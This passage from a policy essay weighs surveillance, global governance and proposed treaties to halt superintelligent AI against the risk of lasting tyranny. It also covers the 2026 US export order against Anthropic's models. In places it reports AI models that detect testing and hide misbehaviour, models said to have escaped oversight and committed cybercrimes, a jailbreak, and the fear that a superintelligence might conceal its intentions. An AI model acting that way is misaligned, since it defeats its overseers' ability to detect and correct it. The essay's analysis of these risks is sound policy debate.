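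Cremer and Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, think these dangers reveal a flaw in the field's methods. Climate scientists' risk assessments now include "response risk", the harm that responses to a danger may do. Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers on human extinction often leave this out. They also criticise those researchers for multiplying enormous stakes by probabilities nobody can estimate, and for assuming that dangerous technology will arrive whatever anyone does. Their counterexample to that assumption is weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to prolong the monsoon. A 1976 treaty banned its hostile use and seems to have curtailed further research.

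They go too far in saying that Bostrom dismisses stopping certain technologies as unrealistic. He calls it unrealistic to halt all technology, but he favours discouraging particular lines of research. Their criticism of his treatment of response risk is stronger. He acknowledges the risk but leaves it for others to weigh, which makes it easy to overlook.

Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on such proposals before a wider public decides whether to approve them, because the public would bear the risk. This check would work best before anyone built the system, since people who can be seen and heard in their own homes would struggle to organise a campaign against it afterwards.

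### Smaller measures

Ćirković thinks people should try to identify dangerous technologies before developing them. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, that would show which lines of research lead towards black balls. He hopes forecasters could learn technology the way a good mechanic knows cars, understanding how the parts fit together and which are likely to fail without knowing every detail of each one. He also wants more work on preventing totalitarianism and on deradicalising people it has damaged.

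The map would help a government make narrower rules, but a complete one would also help anyone who wanted a black ball to find one. Its makers would have to keep parts of it secret, and Szilard's problem in the thought experiment shows how hard that could be.

Bostrom also suggests starting with partial solutions, such as tracking dangerous materials, vetting people who work in certain laboratories and checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. If governments did this early enough, the virologist's machines might never reach people's garages. These measures need only ordinary regulation, so the standing rule doesn't discourage them. But Bostrom says they protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

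### The assumption that decides the answer

The break-even formula shows which of these disagreements matters most. Let C be a devastation as Bostrom defines it. He thinks surveillance and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, so suppose they would remove 90% of the danger. Suppose also that the system pays for itself, as he thinks it might, so its certain costs are zero. If a lasting tyranny would be as bad as the devastation, the break-even probability is the added chance of tyranny divided by 0.9.

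Caplan's guesses imply that merging the world into one country would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a lasting tyranny, which gives a break-even probability of 22%. Tabarrok gives no figures, but he expects the system to remove much less of the danger and add a greater risk of tyranny, so the table also includes less favourable values.

| Added chance of lasting tyranny | System removes 90% of the danger | Removes 30% |
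|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 22% | 67% |
| 50% | 56% | never worth it |

Lowering effectiveness from 90% to 30% triples the break-even probability, but raising the chance of tyranny from 1% to 50% multiplies it by 50. Someone who thinks the hypothesis is 10% likely to be true should therefore support the panopticon if its safeguards are excellent, and reject it if they are as weak as Caplan's guesses suggest. The answer depends mostly on the chance of tyranny, which Bostrom chose not to discuss, so readers can't decide whether to support the panopticon from his paper alone.

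These assumptions probably favour surveillance. They ignore how unpleasant it would be to be watched all day, and they treat permanent tyranny as no worse than a disaster that civilisation could recover from. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people. If a lasting tyranny would be twice as bad as the devastation, every figure in the table doubles. Bostrom set his threshold for devastation well below extinction, which made his hypothesis more likely to be true but extreme remedies harder to justify.

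### Building the capacity without using it

Bostrom doubts there would be time to set up surveillance after a black ball appeared. He imagines that a top laboratory published a paper last week and that a blogger is about to explain how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. There might be only hours or days of warning, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, and international agreement could take even longer. America and the Soviet Union both accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet they agreed to only limited disarmament after decades of effort.

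Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity for intense surveillance in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intended to use the system that way. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police may switch on only with a warrant. The police might obey the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would be available to anyone who later wanted to misuse them.

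Bostrom replies that the designers could use cryptography so that the system works only when several independent bodies agree, and shows each official only what they need to see. He calls this "structured transparency" and thinks it may be technically possible, though he doesn't claim that anyone would manage it in practice. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times could reduce the risk of totalitarianism by removing the need for a rushed, less well-meaning one during a crisis.

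Keyholders would help only while they stayed independent. If five independent keyholders each had a 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse, all five would agree only once in 100,000 times. But if one party appointed them all, they would tend to decide alike, and the chance could be closer to 10%. The American surveillance oversight board lost its quorum in 2025, which shows how quickly a government can weaken such a check.

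A standby system would also be hard to leave switched off until it was needed. Engineers would have to train its software to recognise harmless behaviour and test it on real people wearing their tags. A system that nobody had used might well fail in its first hour, when Bostrom wants it to work.

One argument for exempting preparation from the standing rule is that a tag that is switched off coerces nobody. A better argument is that without the exemption, the rule would in effect be an absolute ban. If it forbids building the system before there is strong evidence, and that evidence arrives only hours before the attack, setting the rule aside then would be too late to help. This is a real drawback of the rule, and it grows with the chance that a black ball would arrive without warning.

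But if the rule exempted all preparation, it would cover very little. A government that owns a system for watching everyone already has most of the power, and can get the rest by changing an order. People also find new uses for existing powers. Sanjay Gandhi's sterilisation drive relied on an emergency that his mother had declared for other reasons, and officials in Zhengzhou used an infection-tracing tool against bank customers.

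The rule should therefore depend on what a bad government could do with the preparation. A secret police would have no use for a stockpile of masks or a network that detects new diseases in sewage. Laws that define emergency powers and their limits in advance can even make a later government less dangerous. Cameras around everyone's necks would be extremely useful to a secret police from the day they worked, so building them requires nearly as much evidence as switching them on.

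By this standard, someone following the rule in 2019 would have welcomed Bostrom's paper as research, campaigned for the controls on biotechnology, and supported small trials of structured transparency that voters could end. They would have opposed a worldwide surveillance network on standby. They would have changed their mind only if an invention had let ordinary people kill on a huge scale, evidence had shown that vaccines and controls on materials couldn't stop it, and at least one government had run a smaller surveillance system without using it against its opponents, then handed it over to them intact.

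## Proposals to halt superintelligent AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks artificial superintelligence would be one of Bostrom's black balls. Such an AI would be much better than people at nearly every mental task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement says that if anyone builds one using present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". The institute wants governments to stop everyone in the world from building one.

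### The danger and the range of estimates

The fear is that people would lose control of such a system and that it would kill them or permanently take away their power. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky traces the danger to how companies make AI. Programmers write a fairly small amount of code that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want. Nobody chose those numbers or understands most of them. He expects some control methods that work on today's systems to fail on a much smarter one, as engineering designs often do when scaled up. Engineers usually learn from such failures and try again, but a superintelligence might hide its intentions until it was too late for a second attempt.

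AI researchers disagree widely about how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was 5%, but the average was about 16% because a minority gave very high figures.

These estimates are rough. AI Impacts asked some respondents a narrower question, how likely the same disaster was to happen because people couldn't control AI, and their median answer was 10%. A disaster can't be more likely to happen from one cause than from any cause, so the wording of the question probably affected the answers strongly. The survey also predates the models now in use. Still, if the outcome were extinction, a 5% chance would mean an expected loss of 400 million lives, eight times the figure for the virologist's plague.

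### The powers MIRI proposes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is MIRI's fullest proposal. It calls for a coalition led by America and China to ban training runs, the long computations that produce new models, above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. People could keep using existing AI that was safe.

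To enforce the limit, the coalition would track the specialised chips that companies use to train AI. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading type in 2023, would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. At a typical rate of use, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit, so smaller collections are a minor threat as long as training methods don't improve.

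The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because better methods would let people do more with fewer chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the bans, but acknowledges that benign AI work would be hard to tell from dangerous work.

The details are provisional. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. It states that its drafters aren't policymakers or experts in international law, and that they expect governments to divide the provisions among several treaties.

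Yudkowsky says such a treaty would have to be backed by force. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data centre, he would want the great powers to tell it to shut the data centre down, and to destroy it with conventional weapons if it refused. He thinks nuclear retaliation is unlikely but would accept the risk. He wants governments to spell this out beforehand because wars often start when one side misreads the other's warnings. On one account, Hitler took Britain's polite diplomatic language in 1939 to mean that it wouldn't fight for Poland.

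On the four-step scale, the chip controls start as strict regulation of one industry, like the Baruch Plan. Member countries would keep their own governments, and America and China could monitor each other. However, the coalition could approach the fourth step if it gained its own means of enforcement and no country could stay outside it. The research ban raises a different worry because counting chips isn't enough to enforce it.

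### Arguments for a lawful ban

Yudkowsky's defence of force depends on its being predictable. In a well-run state, people know they won't go to prison if they pay their taxes, and he thinks most people rightly find this less frightening than violence they can't foresee. A ban on superintelligence would be easy for most people to obey, because hardly anybody wants to spend billions of dollars smuggling chips into an illegal data centre.

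He also thinks the ban would have to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in California. A law in one country would leave most of the danger in place. He rejects attacks on AI companies and their staff, such as the firebombing of the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for the same reason: other researchers would carry on the work. In the break-even formula, a private attack removes almost none of the danger, however certain the attacker is that it exists.

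Some critics argue that the belief that AI will cause human extinction must be false because somebody could use it to justify violence. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning deranged, and he is right that a belief's political uses don't affect whether it is true. But his reply doesn't answer people who accept the danger and still fear giving governments the power to halt AI development.

A commenter on the essay disputes the link between state force and predictability, pointing out that governments often make exceptions to their own rules. The British government detained Harry Sabini in 1940 partly because his father was Italian, and he couldn't have avoided detention by obeying the law. A treaty banning large clusters of chips would be fairly predictable, but one banning "dangerous research" might be much less so, because a mathematician wouldn't always know which results would make training cheaper.

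Soares argued in 2023 that even a committed libertarian can support restricting AI companies. A factory that fills the air with lead dust harms its neighbours, so its owner should pay for the damage. If the owner can't pay, letting the factory run subsidises taking risks with other people's lives. An AI company that kills everyone could never pay compensation afterwards, so Soares thinks it should pay everybody in advance for accepting the risk, an arrangement he calls "apocalypse insurance".

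American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that price, a company that imposed a 1% risk of death on each of eight billion people would owe them $800 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output. Even a one in 10,000 risk would cost $8 trillion. Soares doesn't expect governments to set up such a payment scheme, so as a last resort he supports a shutdown enforced by states, although he has little confidence that it would work.

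Soares makes a good argument for restricting people who endanger others without their consent. But the same principle applies to the people who design the ban. A worldwide enforcement system with a 1% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny also imposes a risk on eight billion people who haven't agreed to it. The argument shows that AI companies have no special right to take such risks, but it doesn't show which risk is larger.

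### Enforcement, tyranny and general-purpose chips

Opponents developed the case against a halt in September 2023, before MIRI's text, with a long "pause" in mind. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He expected a short pause to grow longer because nobody knows how to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. If companies needed such proof before resuming, he doubted they could provide it within decades.

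Barnett's argument about a police state rests on the falling cost of training AI. He estimated that 10²⁴ operations might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI, and that this much computing cost about $1 million in 2023. MIRI later chose the same number for its training limit. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even a ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive would delay cheap training by only about a decade. Better algorithms would reduce the cost further. Researchers can improve algorithms with small experiments and publish them as text, so stopping this progress would mean policing what Barnett calls ordinary free speech.

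He compares countries that resist a pause with tax havens. Governments would all collect more tax if none undercut the others, but tax havens persist because each one profits from setting lower taxes. A country could profit far more from AI than from low taxes.

A commenter replied that people and states would almost certainly prefer ending a pause to living under totalitarianism. On this view, a pause that needed a police state would collapse. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, so totalitarian government isn't a remote possibility. Both may be right, since voters in a democracy might well abandon the pause, while an autocrat could welcome a reason to monitor everyone's computers.

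In the same month, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that governments were very unlikely to agree on a global pause, and that the world government needed to enforce one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. She also argued that a pause in only some countries would send the least cautious researchers to other countries. Illegal laboratories in the countries that paused could still rent computers abroad, and would probably care less about safety than legal ones.

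She also worried that when a pause ended, companies could suddenly train much more powerful systems, with little time to learn from mistakes. If chips kept improving at their 2006 to 2021 rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. This is a serious problem for a pause that covers only software. MIRI's agreement partly addresses it by controlling who may hold the chips, but that requires the strong enforcement Belrose feared.

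In 2025 a forum author known as dsj challenged the comparison between AI controls and nuclear treaties. Large quantities of uranium are useful mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so anyone trying to stop only their dangerous uses may have to monitor everyone's use of them. Dsj, who had advised the American government on chip exports, spent months looking for a way to do this without invading users' privacy and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

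Yudkowsky still relies on the nuclear precedent, which is partly relevant because training a large model takes a huge facility that uses a lot of electricity, and such a facility is easier to find than a person typing a question. But dsj's objection becomes stronger as the controls reach smaller collections of chips, and a limit of 16 chips would cover many universities and ordinary businesses. The author does support some export controls and rules requiring chip sellers to know who their customers are.

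### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Barnett complained that the arguments for an AI catastrophe were abstract, partly because he thought GPT-4 understood most moral distinctions about as well as an ordinary adult. That complaint is much weaker now. Yudkowsky writes that the latest models usually detect when somebody is testing them and may try to hide misbehaviour, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

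Political demands have also changed. In a letter to the Senate published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies cited models that had escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes. The coalition called for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to pass stronger laws, but not for a worldwide halt.

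This evidence matters for the standing rule, but it supports some claims more than others. A model that hides its misbehaviour is direct evidence that companies can lose control of AI. It is weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, since today's models are much less capable and people have regained control of them so far. It provides almost no evidence that inspectors could find a secret laboratory in another country.

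### Carlsmith on domestic and international restraint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes the danger seriously and still has doubts about a worldwide halt. He thinks governments should prepare to slow AI down and do so when safety requires it, but he sees enforcing rules between rival countries as a very different problem from enforcing them within one.

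Domestically, Carlsmith would require each company to submit a detailed safety case before taking a dangerous step. A neutral regulator would approve or reject it, as regulators already do with aircraft and medicines. The regulator would need no powerful AI of its own, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without building any. Companies could keep competing and keep their secrets from each other. He thinks this system would add little to governments' power, because they already regulate new technologies this way.

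There is no neutral international regulator that every country trusts. Suppose an American company wants permission to train a new model. International inspectors might need to see its most valuable methods to judge whether the plan is safe, and American officials would assume that any Chinese inspector would pass those methods to Beijing. If the Chinese government had a secret project, the inspection would help that project. Rivals could solve this by sharing all their methods or merging into a single project. But the leader would lose its advantage by sharing, and a merger would give whoever ran the project enormous power.

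A simple ban avoids the problem because nobody has to approve anything. But Carlsmith thinks a halt should usually allow safety research and a way to approve new systems once they are safe. He also doubts that governments could keep up a complete ban for decades.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about persuading countries to join, because a country may have reason to race only if it expects its rival to race. People often assume instead that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing whatever its rival does. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither races. A country that expects its rival to race therefore has reason to race too. But if its rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which is probably not worth whatever power it might win.

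If governments believed numbers like these, they would mostly want to comply with a treaty and would need less coercion to do so. But one government that thinks the danger is imaginary could still ruin the treaty. Persuading doubters with good evidence would therefore also reduce the power needed to enforce it.

### Policing algorithms

Chips are a promising target for control because a few companies dominate their manufacture and large data centres are hard to hide. Algorithms, the methods for making an AI learn, are harder to control because a researcher can write them down or memorise them.

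Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half years. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a halt because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

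A government can deter most such research inside its own borders by making it illegal. Checking what a hostile government's researchers are doing is much harder. Satellites might find a large data centre, but to detect research, inspectors would have to follow people, read their messages and search ordinary computers. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed for high confidence "extremely scary in itself" and considers it much worse than chip controls.

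He concludes that controlling chips could plausibly delay superintelligent AI by a few years without much policing of ideas, but that a halt of several decades might be impossible to enforce. This narrows his disagreement with Barnett, who predicted a police state if a pause lasted more than a few decades. It also exposes a weakness in MIRI's proposal, because the research ban that would help the chip limits last is also the part that most needs the kind of surveillance the rule warns against.

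### Concentrated power with or without a halt

Carlsmith's main worry is that restraint could concentrate power, especially under plans in which one country uses AI to gain overwhelming military strength and then makes everyone else stop. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a related plan in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported them. The coalition could then enforce a halt without China's consent, but it would also be close to the fourth step.

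Restraint could help authoritarian governments too, if democracies slowed down and their rivals didn't. A treaty that made the leading country share its methods could have the same effect. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this.

But power could also become concentrated without a halt. A company or government that controlled the first superintelligence might be able to defeat every rival, and even weaker AI could do much of the work of a secret police. A few years' delay would give legislatures and courts time to prepare. Barnett accepted in a comment that AI might make totalitarianism easier, but thought it would be self-defeating to build a totalitarian state to prevent one.

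The fair comparison is between the chance of tyranny with a halt and the chance without one. Suppose unrestrained AI has a 10% chance of producing a lasting tyranny. If a halt reduced that to 4% but enforcing it added 3 percentage points, the total would be 7%, and the halt would make people safer from tyranny as well as from extinction. If enforcement added 20 points, the total would be 24%. Nobody can measure these chances well, but counting only one source of tyranny biases the comparison.

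Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do, and using sunset clauses. His domestic model also separates the people who approve AI from the people who own it. These safeguards would be most useful in a system based on chips, where outsiders could check how many chips a country had declared. They would be weaker in a system that watched researchers, because its officials would have a good excuse to keep most of the evidence secret.

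### How long a halt is worth

A long halt would also delay any benefits of superintelligence. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom calculated that delaying new technology by more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, because so many people might live in the future. In a 2026 paper on timing, he considers only people alive now and concludes that even a perfectly run halt should usually last no more than a few years.

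Carlsmith explains that if safe superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives, everyone who dies during a halt misses that chance, so each year of delay has to reduce the risk enough to justify those deaths. In a simplified version of the model, the annual fall in risk has to exceed the annual death rate multiplied by the chance that superintelligence built now would turn out well.

If superintelligence built today had a 20% chance of killing everyone and 0.75% of people died each year, waiting another year would be worthwhile as long as it cut the danger by more than 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom assumes an annual death rate of 2.5%, because people have an average of 40 years left, which raises the required reduction to two points. Carlsmith considers that rate too high. If the initial danger were 99%, very little would be lost by waiting, because those who died in the meantime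 would have had only a 1% chance of benefiting anyway. A halt could still last too long if the danger stopped falling.

Carlsmith thinks future generations should count for much more than they do in Bostrom's new paper. But a halt exposes them to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered plagues, which he puts at about 0.1% a year. He expects the first few years of safety research to reduce the danger from AI by more than that. Advocates who want to wait for a formal proof of safety, however long it takes, do not account for these other dangers.

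The first years of a halt are therefore likely to be the most useful, and chip controls also work best in those years. A fixed end date would limit both the delay and the government's power, though Barnett's warning about pauses that keep growing still applies. The date would help only if legislatures could refuse in practice to renew the halt and companies had a clear way to show that a new system was safe enough.

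### The American order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could withdraw an AI model under existing law. On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting companies to let officials vet their most advanced models before release, which ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports was voluntary. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public the following week. On 12 June the company received a government letter barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related but more restricted Mythos 5.

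The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. It understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

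The government's legal authority came from export controls. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. This letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries and a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

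It is doubtful whether these laws covered the order. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that a foreigner who asks Fable a question receives an answer and never sees the numbers or code that make up the model. The department's own rules treat cloud computing as a service outside these controls, and they don't treat a technology as released just because someone could access it. The department's best reply would be that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

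Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a security review. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

The order suspended two models over cybersecurity and didn't stop anyone from developing superintelligence. It was too narrow to count as extreme power, but it failed Hayek's test for ordinary regulation because the government hadn't announced the rule beforehand. It shows that officials can act within hours when they think a model is dangerous. It also shows why the legal process matters, since neither the public nor the company could properly check the government's reasons. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

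### The American bills and the Manchester Compact

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three bills to regulate advanced AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and Congress hadn't passed any of them.

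On 30 November the office of Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to promote an international agreement on keeping humans in control of AI. The "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

| Proposal | Main powers | Place on the scale |
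|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, without binding federal safety standards | First step |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | First step |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Put government evaluators inside companies and limit how fast AI abilities grow | First step |
| Manchester Compact | Agree international principles, with no enforcement powers announced | Below the first step |
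| MIRI's agreement | Limit chips, training and research worldwide | Starts near the first step, could approach the fourth |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest of the three bills because it would let the government limit how fast AI improves, which could amount to a domestic pause. Companies could still challenge the government's decisions in court, and a later Congress could repeal the act. Hashim and colleagues point out that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

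The standing rule doesn't discourage support for these bills, and an expected loss of hundreds of millions of lives is a strong reason to accept substantial downsides. But the bills can't stop a foreign laboratory, so they remove only part of the danger.

A temporary international limit on the largest training runs would need stronger evidence, because it would give governments new powers over each other's industries. Someone who holds the rule could support one now if it had an end date, relied on counting chips and allowed safety research to continue. They should oppose a worldwide system for watching researchers until there is much more evidence. This might include AI systems that repeatedly escaped and resisted efforts to stop them, a serious but failed attempt at chip controls, and a trial showing that inspectors could find hidden research without spying on everyone else.

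Yudkowsky's best objection is that the first AI able to provide such clear evidence might also be the last one people build. This is a good reason to prepare early, starting with measures that would be of little use to a secret police, such as a register of large data centres, and chips that can verifiably record how much training they have done. That criterion rules out a system for reading every AI researcher's messages.
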